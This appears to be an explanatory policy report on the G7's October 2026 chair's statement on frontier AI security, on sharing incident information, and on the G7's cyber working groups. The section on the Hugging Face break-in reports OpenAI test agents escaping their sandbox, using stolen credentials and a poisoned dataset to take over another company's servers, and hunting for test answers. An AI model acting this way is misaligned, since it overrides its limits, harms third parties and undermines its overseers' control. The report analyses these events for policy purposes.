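# The G7's October 2026 talks on sharing information and rapidly reporting cyberattacks that involve advanced AI

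## How the G7 works and what an AI cyberattack is

The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose governments meet through the year to align their policies. The European Union also takes part. On 20 October 2026, the group's digital and technology ministers met online, with France as chair, to discuss the security of the most capable AI models, including how governments should tell one another about risks and incidents. France then published a chair's statement that lists options. The meeting produced no binding scheme, which is less surprising given how little institutional structure the G7 has.

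### The G7 and its documents

The leaders of six countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, outside Paris, to discuss the world economy after the oil shock. Canada joined a year later, and the European Community began attending in 1977. The group is not based on a treaty and has no secretariat, court or budget of its own. It works by consensus, so a member that later changes its mind breaks no law. A rule that binds a company or agency, such as a duty to report a breach within a set number of hours, must come from national law, from EU law in the case of France, Germany and Italy, or from a separate agreement between states.

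The G7 has no secretariat, so the presidency does that work. One member chairs the group for a calendar year, sets the agenda, hosts the leaders' summit and drafts most of the texts. France has the chair in 2026, and by the usual rotation the United States follows in 2027. The EU does not take a turn. This arrangement is cheap and flexible, but a new presidency can end an unfinished project just by leaving it off the agenda.

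Below the leaders, the G7 works in tracks, each run by one kind of ministry, such as digital, finance or foreign affairs, with its own officials and calendar. An attack on a bank carried out with an AI model would concern at least those three tracks, and the G7 has separate cyber groups for security agencies, financial authorities and diplomats.

How much a G7 text commits governments depends on who agreed to it. Heads of government adopt a leaders' statement after their personal representatives, known as sherpas, have negotiated the wording. For a ministerial declaration, all the ministers in a track agree to the text. The presidency issues a chair's statement in its own name to summarize a discussion. Other governments may well have commented on a draft, but they don't have to defend what it says. If a chair's statement lists an option, that is good evidence that members discussed it, but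 only weak evidence that a particular member, such as the United States or Japan, wants it. A presidency may choose a chair's statement because members disagreed or because there was no time to negotiate, and readers can't tell which from the form alone.

Even the most important of these texts is a political promise. In June 2018, President Trump withdrew US support for the leaders' communiqué within hours of the end of the Charlevoix summit in Canada, and the other members had no legal remedy. Voluntary texts can still influence what companies do. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI but has no power to enforce it.

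### Models, agents and three kinds of attack

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The chair's statement of 20 October also uses the term for systems built on such models. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next, but it can still do the same damage to a badly defended network.

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools. These can be ordinary tools, such as the command line, programming language Python, browser and software installer that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it gave agents in its research environment. Agents are a security problem because they combine autonomy with access to systems and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, and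 its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The agencies warn against giving agents overly broad access to outside systems and data, and note that agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

"AI cyberattack" can mean three different things: people attacking with the help of AI, an AI agent breaking into a system without being told to, or an attack on an AI system itself. The distinction matters because the three differ in who first has the useful information and who has to act.

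In the most familiar kind of AI cyberattack, people use AI to help them attack, and one of the G7's own participants has been a victim. Attackers compromised the European Commission in October 2026, reportedly using a tool named Artex (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Artex is an "agentic offensive framework", software that lets an AI model run an attack largely by itself. Such frameworks began as aids for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weak points. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. Because these attacks have a human culprit, police and intelligence services know roughly how to deal with them.

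An AI system can itself be the target of a cyberattack. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, at first under the name Clawdbot. A developer's audit, posted on HN Showcase, describes two weaknesses. The agent did not check where incoming connections came from, so any website its owner visited could take control of it and copy credentials off the machine. Attackers also filled an unvetted store of add-ons for the agent with a program that steals passwords. The audit is one developer's work and polemical in tone, so its details deserve some caution, but it is clear why attackers would want to hijack an agent that holds its owner's credentials.

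One case did the most to make the subject urgent in 2026, and it is also the best-documented case of an AI agent breaking in without being told to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into it during a test at OpenAI. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report, both dated 26 August.

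The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the model must exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards, inside isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident.

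The first failure was that the agents could communicate at all. Their machines were isolated except for access to Artifactory, an internal store from which agents could install software. Since May, agents had been leaving each other notes there, and some had found a way through it to the internet. People at OpenAI saw parts of this. One team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet again.

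The agents looked for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to expose some of the Hugging Face servers' own secrets when they processed it. Agents were soon running commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one process on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories.

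In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. One agent's reasoning log contains the remark "This is arguably unauthorized", followed by "Yet goal solution". The agents' efforts did not even help them pass the test. Most of them had already worked out the right flag from public code, but they had read that the published version of ExploitGym checks how a model obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

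"Without being told to" needs qualifying. OpenAI had told the models to hack the software in the test, but nobody had told them to leave their isolated machines or access another company's systems. OpenAI therefore writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". A sceptic could answer that a firm that strips the safeguards from a hacking model and sets it impossible hacking tasks has done much of the directing. The dispute matters less for the design of a reporting scheme, because the victim's servers were compromised either way.

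Nine days passed between the first command on Hugging Face's servers and the discovery of where it had come from. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous agent system drove the attack "end to end", and that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to a cache of stolen credentials. On 20 July the two companies' security teams made the connection when they compared their findings and saw that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. OpenAI announced its part in the incident the next day.

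During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines.

So on 16 July, Hugging Face could not have said whether it was facing a criminal using an AI tool or an agent that had escaped its owner's control. Because the attack came in through a poisoned dataset, it was also an attack on an AI platform. The three kinds of AI cyberattack are defined by cause, which may be the last thing a victim learns. The Hugging Face case is not the only one. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI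 agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

### The threat in autumn 2026

Some of the evidence for urgency predates the ministers' meeting, although some of the most quoted evidence does not. The Hugging Face break-in had been public for three months by 20 October. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in an alert that AI would transform attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote, as quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

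Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. The article came out after the ministers met, but the figure covers the days just before the meeting. The number of attacks may be lower than the number of reports, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the 830 reports cover all unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved.

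On 3 November, after the meeting, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He pointed to the large number of software flaws that companies were finding and fixing. Martin noted that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting them.

Three weeks later, in a notice of 24 November titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, affecting organisations in several sectors. Private security companies were also tracking a rise, according to the headline of Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Martin's account of the notice gives no figure for the British rise, so it can't be compared with the Japanese one.

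The NCSC said attackers had become faster and more persistent, and their costs had fallen, largely because they could pair offensive frameworks such as Artex with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not "new or novel", and the tools gave them no capability beyond that of a typical attacker. Good basic security would have stopped nearly all of the activity. Martin reported that the frameworks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency cautioned that later ones might be stealthier. The NCSC takes a similar longer-term view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, where it expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but not to change their goals much.

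On 5 December the FBI added a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The warning suggests a wide range of targets, but it does not show how frequent the campaigns were or whether they began before or after the ministers met.

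"Not novel" is a judgement about what attackers were doing with cheap tools that autumn, not about what AI can do. The agents at OpenAI had found and used previously unknown flaws in July. A week after its November notice, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, a simulated network with no planted flaw.

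The G7 ministers met to discuss frontier models, but much of the autumn's rise in attacks involved cheap open models that no frontier developer can monitor or switch off. The two are connected mostly by timing, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match what its own did in July. Information about a frontier model's abilities is therefore most useful to defenders in the months before cheaper models match them.

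## What the ministers discussed on 20 October 2026

The G7's digital and technology ministers met on 20 October for the second time in 2026. France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the meeting online, and the agenda was AI security and the protection of minors on the internet. All seven members and the EU took part, as did the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that studies and coordinates economic policy. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined by invitation, but only for the item on minors.

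The discussion of AI security therefore stayed inside the G7 and the OECD. Governments can more easily trust one another with sensitive information in a small group, but this one left out countries that would need that information. Australia, where an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June, is not a G7 member and had no seat of its own.

Japan's communications ministry published the results on 21 October and released a provisional Japanese translation of the chair's statement. 春夏冬 (Akinai), who edits the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, went through that translation point by point in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). Any English phrase taken from this article has been translated into Japanese and back, so the official English wording may differ.

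### A declaration in May, a chair's statement in October

The October meeting followed up two earlier ones. On 29 May, the digital ministers met in Paris and adopted a declaration, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). In the declaration, which begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", they make joint commitments (G7, 2026). In October, by contrast, France summarised the discussion in its own name.

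The other meeting was the leaders' summit at Evian from 15 to 17 June. The leaders said that financial regulators, banks and technology companies need to share information and coordinate because of the risks of frontier models, as summarised in MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). They also assigned finance ministers and central bank governors to examine how AI could help or harm the financial sector.

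For banks and their regulators, heads of government had already backed sharing information about frontier AI four months before the digital ministers took it up. The October statement extends the idea to frontier models in general, but it is a weaker kind of document. The members agreed to the points that their leaders or ministers adopted in May or June, while for points that appear only in October, there is just France's account that the members discussed them.

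### The risks France listed

France began the statement by saying that rapid progress in AI and its wide deployment could raise productivity, improve public services and advance science and medicine. It then divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to people losing control of a model. The second is misuse by malicious actors, either for hostile cyber activity or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

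In the May declaration, the G7 ministers had already recognised that malicious actors could misuse AI in the same fields. Neither text mentions nuclear weapons, which officials usually add to this list. Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) reports that the G7's foreign ministers returned to the subject in November, when they warned in a statement from Paris that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime. Governments find it fairly easy to agree about misuse because they can blame someone else for it.

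Unintended behaviour is more awkward, since the source may be a company in a member country that was running a test. The July break-in at Hugging Face is an example. It is less clear what France meant by cybersecurity problems. Because the phrase appears next to unintended behaviour and separately from misuse, it most likely refers to weaknesses in the models and the systems built on them, such as a personal agent that an attacker can hijack. If so, the two families cover all three kinds of AI cyberattack.

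These categories would work poorly on a reporting form, though. When Hugging Face made the break-in public, it could not have told an official whether the cause was "misuse" or "unintended behaviour".

France also said that companies develop and deploy frontier models across borders and that the effects cross borders too, so the opportunities and risks are global by nature. The statement gives this as the French presidency's own view and does not attribute it to the members as a group. 春夏冬 reads the passage as a sign that the talks were about how to manage the technology across countries, not whether to stop developing it. Japan's Communist Party had asked the Japanese government to press other countries for a pause or ban on the most advanced AI, but the G7 discussion did not start from that position.

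### What developers could do, and when

According to the statement, the discussion showed that members' approaches within their own jurisdictions were converging. The ministers and representatives then discussed measures that providers of frontier models could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's development, both before a company deploys it or puts it on the market and while it is in use.

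The reference to every stage is the most useful part of the passage. Rules that applied only once a company launched a product would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The wording could cover a model that no customer will ever use, depending on how a government interprets "development".

The passage does not require developers to act. The ministers discussed what providers could do, but the passage describes the measures only as "various" and "appropriate" and gives no examples. A company that already tests its models before release could say that it complies, even if its tests are poor.

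### Sharing information on risks and incidents

The statement's main point on cooperation is that G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach (協調し収れんした in the ministry's Japanese) to understanding, identifying and sharing information on the risks and incidents connected with frontier models. France used a stronger verb here than for developers' measures, describing the approach as something the members need rather than just something they discussed.

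"Convergent" is a weaker word than "common", however. Suppose one member gives developers a day to report a dangerous flaw and another gives them a week. If the second shortens its deadline to three days, their approaches have converged, but a company that operates in both countries still has two deadlines to meet and probably two forms to fill in. The word suits governments that want to keep their own laws, but it will be hard to tell whether members have kept to it, because almost any change that brings their rules closer together counts.

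The approach is also between governments. Companies appear only in a later passage, where France wrote that it would be useful to draw on the work of national bodies and international organisations, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. Governments can share only what they know, and in July two companies had the facts. OpenAI announced its part a day after learning of it. Another developer might wait for its lawyers' advice, and a voluntary arrangement would let it do so unless a national law already required it to report.

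France named the existing work it had in mind:

- INAMES, the network through which government AI institutes work together on testing
- the standards bodies ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, of which the last two are European
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers publish voluntary accounts of how they manage risk

All of these measure, compare or standardise. They could help members describe risks in the same terms, which matters a good deal if Italy is to understand a warning from Japan. But the work is slow and would give little immediate help to a hospital or ministry with intruders on its servers. National cybersecurity agencies are better placed to help in an emergency, but the statement covers them only under the general heading of members' national bodies.

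The members also stressed that the G7 could play a unique role as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate on the security of frontier models. This claim has some merit, because the group includes the United States, where OpenAI is based, and several countries whose companies and public services depend on American models. The statement does not specify what the G7 would do in that role that the bodies on the list do not.

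### The option of a high-level group

The statement is worded very carefully on coordination. The members were able to consider several potential ways of strengthening it, building on the G7's existing channels. One was a dedicated high-level group, which would make it easier for the different G7 tracks to coordinate, including when something serious and fast-moving happens with frontier models that cuts across their fields. 春夏冬 points out that the ministers did not decide to create this group. It is the only option that this account of the statement identifies.

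A footnote lists four existing channels: the digital ministers' own working group, the Cybersecurity Working Group, the financial authorities' Cyber Expert Group and the diplomats' Ise-Shima Cyber Group. France specified that the last two belong to the finance and foreign affairs tracks under the French presidency. The reference to the French presidency may just be good drafting, but it allows for a later presidency to arrange these groups differently, which would also change the gaps that the new group would have to bridge.

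The word "including" in France's phrase leaves open whether the group would meet only in a crisis or in quiet months too. A group that met only in a crisis would need criteria for when to meet and someone with the authority to convene it. One that also met in quiet months would need an agenda and a regular chair. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the senior officials could take decisions or would only keep one another informed.

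### How firm each point is

The G7 members adopted no text on 20 October, so they did not formally agree to anything new on AI security. The status of each point depends on which verb France used to describe it and on whether an earlier G7 text already contained it.

| Point | How it appears in the October statement | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for cyber activity and for chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | A risk of frontier models | Agreed, because the ministers adopted it in the May declaration |
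| Cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour | A risk of frontier models | Recorded by the chair |
| Measures by developers before and after release | Ministers and representatives discussed them | Discussed |
| A coordinated and convergent approach to sharing information | Something the members need | Discussed, with a conclusion by the chair; leaders agreed in June on the need to share information in finance |
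| Use of existing bodies and frameworks | Useful | Discussed, with a conclusion by the chair |
| A high-level group | One of several potential ways to coordinate | Option only |

The approach to sharing information is the hardest of these to classify, but "discussed, with a conclusion by the chair" is a safer description than "agreed". "Agreed" would be fair, since France would hardly have written that the members need such an approach if one of them had objected in the meeting. But a government that later declined to share something could correctly say that it had never adopted that sentence.

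Under the item on minors, France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks that young people face online. According to the Japanese ministry, discussions on launching it will follow. Like the high-level group, the platform is only a proposal, but it has a sponsor and a next step, neither of which France gave for the group.

### Where "rapid reporting" and "joint response" come from

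The October statement is about sharing information on risks and incidents. Rapid reporting of AI cyberattacks and a joint response to them are not among the points of the statement that 春夏冬 sets out, or among the minister's remarks that the Japanese ministry published. Sharing information is broader and less demanding. Two governments could do it by exchanging a summary of the year's incidents every December, whereas rapid reporting requires one party to notify another within a set time.

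The material from the meeting mentions speed in contexts other than reporting. The passage on the high-level group refers to developments in frontier AI that may be fast-moving. Japan's minister wanted the Hiroshima AI Process to respond nimbly to new risks and advances in technology. Neither phrase sets a deadline for reporting, though either could easily be taken to mean "rapid reporting".

The closest match for "joint response" comes from the finance track. Three days before the digital ministers met, InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reported that G7 countries would hold joint exercises on cyberattacks against banks and payment services, with particular attention to attackers who use advanced AI. The exercises are meant to test whether authorities can detect a threat in time, exchange information and coordinate their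 response. The two stories are easy to confuse, but they concern different ministries, and a plan to rehearse a coordinated response in finance is not a decision by digital ministers to respond jointly.

The digital ministers did not promise rapid reporting, so it is fairer to judge the G7 later on whether its members share information on frontier AI incidents in a more coordinated way than they did before October.

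### What a working scheme would still need

春夏冬's account mentions no definition of an incident, deadline, list of contacts or funding. A chair's statement doesn't usually include such details, so their absence doesn't show that the members oppose them. But officials could not run a scheme without them, and the events of the summer show why.

When a company would have to report depends on how "incident" is defined. If the term includes any case in which an agent gets round the limits of its test environment, the alarm that OpenAI's monitoring tool raised on 27 June could have led to a report two weeks before the break-in. There was nothing to report until July if an incident requires damage to somebody else's systems. Because the statement covers "risks" as well as "incidents", a government could argue that it should have heard about the alarm under either definition, but companies can't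 base a reporting procedure on that argument.

A reporting deadline has a similar difficulty, because it depends on when the period begins. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the company noticed an intruder days before anyone learned that it was a frontier model, so "within 24 hours" could have meant either of two dates.

Contacts are a more practical matter. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, a Saturday. A government that learned of such a break-in at the weekend would need to know which office in each of the other capitals would answer the phone, and whether to call the cybersecurity agency, the AI institute or the ministry whose minister had attended the G7 meeting. The four channels in the footnote do not help here, because they are groups of officials rather than people on duty.

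Each member would have to pay for the staff who receive, check and pass on reports. France did not estimate how many staff would be needed or set a deadline for the ministers to decide on the high-level group.

### How Japan, France and Canada have presented the talks

Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, took part himself; in May the ministry had sent its state minister, Noriko Horiuchi. Fujii said it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models, and described the Hiroshima AI Process as a common foundation for governing AI internationally. Japan began that process when it chaired the G7 in 2023, so it has an interest in the group building on it.

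Fujii offered to cooperate on safety with the other G7 countries, the OECD and others, for example by assessing risks and sharing information. He also offered to spread the G7's values through the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the Hiroshima process. It had 70 members, including the EU, by August 2026. Finally, he offered to work with like-minded countries and the Global South to create an "ecosystem" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

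Only the offer to cooperate on safety directly concerns cyberattacks, and it does not specify which information Japan would share or how soon. The other two concern diplomacy and industry. The Friends Group could become useful if the G7 wanted to warn non-member countries, since attackers can use a cheap model against a badly defended network anywhere. However, Fujii proposed it as a way to share values, which is easier than sharing warnings.

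春夏冬 says the statement's preference for existing work gives Japan an advantage, because Japan can bring in the framework it runs. If the G7 designed a new international body instead, its members would have to argue from scratch over who leads it. The article also warns that the four channels fall under different ministries, so Japan would have to settle in advance how they will work together if it wants to take part in a high-level group from its first discussions.

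On 5 November, French and Japanese officials held their regular dialogue on digital policy in Tokyo, the first in almost two years. Under the heading of AI security, the French side explained its work on frameworks to make AI trustworthy and the results of the G7 digital ministers' meeting, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). The ministers had met twice that year, so the French officials may not have meant the October meeting, though the AI security heading fits it better than it fits the broad agenda of the May meeting.

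The dialogue is modest evidence that the subject was still under discussion. At the previous one, in December 2024, the corresponding item was just "AI". The two governments announced no new agreement or joint project this time, and in its summary the Japanese ministry ended each topic by noting that both sides had discussed their efforts. They plan to meet again in 2027, after France's presidency has ended.

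On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his international counterparts about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The chair's statement four weeks later was less ambitious, pointing to existing bodies and possibly a group of senior officials. That group may be what remained of the Canadian idea after other governments had considered it, or the two may be unrelated. An organisation could have its own staff and budget and keep working between meetings, whereas senior officials would have to fit the group's work around their jobs at home.

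## The G7 groups involved and their other work on AI and cybersecurity in 2026

Whether the G7 needs a new high-level group depends partly on what its existing groups can already do. France named four of them in the October statement. Governments created these groups between 2015 and 2024 for different purposes, and their members have different expertise. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a security agency could pass on the addresses the attack came from, and a bank supervisor could find out which banks kept data on the platform. Diplomats would have a view on whether another government was behind it. Digital ministries are closer to the question of what an unreleased model can do, though they would usually have to ask the developer.

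### The Digital and Technology Working Group

The officials in this group work for the ministries in charge of digital policy and prepare the ministers' meetings. France's footnote described the members of the Cybersecurity Working Group and the Cyber Expert Group but, as 春夏冬 notes, not those of this group. The lead ministry varies by country. In Japan it is the communications ministry, while in France the ministry of economy and finance published the May declaration. The current series of ministers' meetings began in April 2016, when Japan hosted one in Takamatsu.

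The group's main product of 2026 is the declaration its ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May. In it, the G7 digital ministers (2026) set four priorities: secure AI, the use of AI by smaller companies, the digital sector's use of energy and other resources, and the safety of minors online. On secure AI, the first priority, the ministers wrote that AI systems and models may "introduce and be subject to certain risks", such as design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The quoted phrase covers both models that harm others and models that others attack. The ministers also recognised that malicious actors could misuse AI.

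The ministers did not say what governments should do when any of this happens. The words "frontier" and "incident" do not appear in the declaration. The closest the ministers came to addressing the sharing of information about dangers was a remark that governments need to understand advanced AI. Their main new promise on AI risks was that France would bring together INAMES members, the OECD and others to discuss how to make methods of assessing those risks easier to compare. If that works, British and Japanese testers who examine the same model could tell whether they disagree about the danger or only about how to measure it.

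CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the French minister, Anne Le Henanff, conceded that firm and detailed American commitments on AI's use of energy and resources were a lot to hope for. She counted it as a success that the United States had accepted that the issue needed discussing. Her remarks are not evidence of an American position on cyberattacks, but they show that France was prepared to accept a modest result to get a text that every member would adopt.

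The ministers also praised the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. According to 春夏冬, 19 organisations reported in the first round, published in April 2025, and 31 in the second, published on 2 October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so all the growth came from other countries. The framework is a good place to start for officials who want to know how a developer manages risk in general. They can't rely on it for news of an attack, because the two rounds were about 18 months apart and companies decide for themselves what to disclose.

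Two other passages in the May declaration, both outside its security section, bear on AI cyberattacks. The ministers noted a French policy paper on AI agents, led by the research institute Inria, in the part about energy and resources. They also promoted openness in AI as a source of innovation and briefly mentioned the need for clarity about "the management of possible risks". By the autumn, attackers were pairing cheap open models with offensive frameworks. A digital ministry that wants more companies to use open models may interpret a report of such an attack differently from a security agency that has to respond to it.

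The group could share test results, developers' accounts of their safeguards and changes in national rules. It is poorly suited to handling evidence from an attack in progress, since digital ministries don't normally run the teams that investigate one. But the digital track already runs "point of contact groups" on semiconductors and on digital standards, so ministers could set up a similar group for frontier AI incidents.

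### What France changed between May and October

Much of the October statement repeats the May declaration. The passage on the benefits of AI is almost identical and includes the same phrase, "transformative opportunities". The sentence on misuse covers the same fields. France also recorded that the ministers had looked for ways to strengthen cooperation based on the May declaration and the Hiroshima AI Process.

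In May the ministers wrote about AI systems and models in general, whereas in October France wrote about frontier models. France also replaced "design flaws" in the list of risks with unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Unlike a design flaw, which an engineer can find and repair, unintended behaviour may come from a model with no obvious defect, as when OpenAI's agents looked for test answers on another company's servers.

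The new wording may be a response to that break-in, which happened between the two meetings. French officials could also have taken the idea from a declaration that all the G7 members signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, since it mentioned unintended problems of control.

In May, the ministers wanted experts to exchange technical advances in detecting AI-generated content, and they wanted more voluntary sharing of good practice on energy. The biggest step in October was to discuss sharing information on risks and incidents, which governments and companies are much less willing to hand over. France also added measures by developers at every stage of a model's development and the option of a high-level group, and it included the standards bodies among the sources of useful work.

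All of the stronger language is therefore in the weaker document, which neither the United States nor any other member has adopted.

### The Cybersecurity Working Group

This group is made up of the members' national cybersecurity agencies, including France's ANSSI and the UK's NCSC. Italy started it during its 2024 presidency, which makes it the youngest of the four. ANSSI hosted this year's first plenary session in Paris on 27 May, two days before the digital ministers also met there. The ministers acknowledged that the group's work had informed their own discussions on AI, so information was passing between at least two G7 bodies months before the October statement, though through documents that officials had time to read.

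In a declaration issued after the session, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) described itself as a platform for coordination and listed better cooperation and information sharing as one of its aims. It chose four priorities for the year: AI, telecoms security, the security of smaller companies, and the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that a future quantum computer could not break.

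The agencies wanted a shared understanding of the cybersecurity risks "from and to" advanced AI systems. The risks from AI are that attackers use it, especially to automate their work. The risks to AI include model poisoning (corrupting a model, for instance by tampering with its training data), theft of sensitive data, and tampering with the software an AI system depends on. The agencies covered two of the three kinds of AI cyberattack and left out the third, in which an agent breaks in without being told to. Their declaration came about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, around the time a team inside OpenAI first noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

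Their advice was mostly traditional. They called for basic security everywhere and argued that, because AI can now help people find software flaws, organisations should fix the most critical ones first. In November the NCSC found that good basic security would have stopped nearly all of the recent activity, which suggests the advice was sound, at least against that autumn's attackers.

#### A list of ingredients for AI

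The group's most concrete product is a list of minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials" (SBOM), which it published in mid-May 2026 after negotiations led by Germany and Italy. An SBOM lists the components of a piece of software. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and an organisation that doesn't know which ones it runs can't easily tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The AI version is meant to let people quickly identify risks and vulnerabilities in AI systems.

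In 2021, the US government proposed seven basic fields for ordinary software, including the supplier, the version and the other components a program depends on. AI systems need more fields, because an attacker can tamper with a model or its training data as well as the code. The example entry below is invented and does not reproduce the G7's list. Most of its rows follow the US fields, and the last two show the kind of detail that matters for AI.

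| Field | Entry for a hospital's letter-sorting assistant |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Example Health Software |
| Component | LetterSort language model |
| Version | 2.1 |
| Unique identifier | A digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the model file |
| Depends on | An open-weight base model, version 4, and a file-loading library, version 1.8 |
| Author and date of the entry | The supplier's security team, 3 June 2026 |
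| Training data | The hospital's old letters and a public dataset downloaded on 12 March 2026 |
| Access | Can read the hospital's inbox but cannot send email |

Suppose researchers discover that someone poisoned the public dataset in February. The hospital can search its entries for the dataset's name and find LetterSort in a few minutes, instead of asking each of its suppliers in turn. If the Italian agency warns the French one about the dataset, it can give the name, version and fingerprint from the same record, so both know they mean the same file.

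However, an SBOM only records what a system consists of, so it would not have shown that OpenAI's agents had left their test environment. It also does not help against a flaw that nobody knows about yet, such as the one the agents used in July to get back onto the internet. Afterwards, it could have helped other companies check whether they ran the same software.

Companies do not have to use the list either. The agencies presented it as one of several kinds of guidance that can help "as appropriate", which leaves each government to decide. The European Commission also says the list can help, and is working on its own action plan on AI and cybersecurity, with support for member states and companies. If the Commission built the list into that plan, companies in three of the seven G7 countries would have a stronger reason to adopt it.

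#### What the agencies could pass on

Of the four groups, this one is best suited to handle the technical details of an attack, such as the flaw that an agent exploited, the credentials it stole and the traces it left in a log, which another agency can act on within hours. But the group has been slow. It counted the SBOM list as work completed under Canada's presidency, which ended in December 2025, yet the list came out four and a half months later. After the May session, the group planned only one more meeting, in the fall, to finish the year's work before the United States takes over the group's presidency in 2027.

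The agencies can talk to one another between meetings, but some have closer ties than others. The NCSC wrote its guidance on AI agents with its Five Eyes partners, and only three of the five countries in that alliance are in the G7. In an emergency, British officials may well turn first to the partners they already work with every week. Japan, France, Germany and Italy, which are outside Five Eyes, would gain the most from a G7 channel that worked as quickly as those existing contacts.

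### The Cyber Expert Group and the leaders' tasks at Evian

Finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Cyber Expert Group in 2015. Its members are cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, and the US Treasury and the Bank of England co-chair it. Unlike the digital officials, they deal with an industry that has long been accountable to regulators, and much of their work is setting out good security practices for banks.

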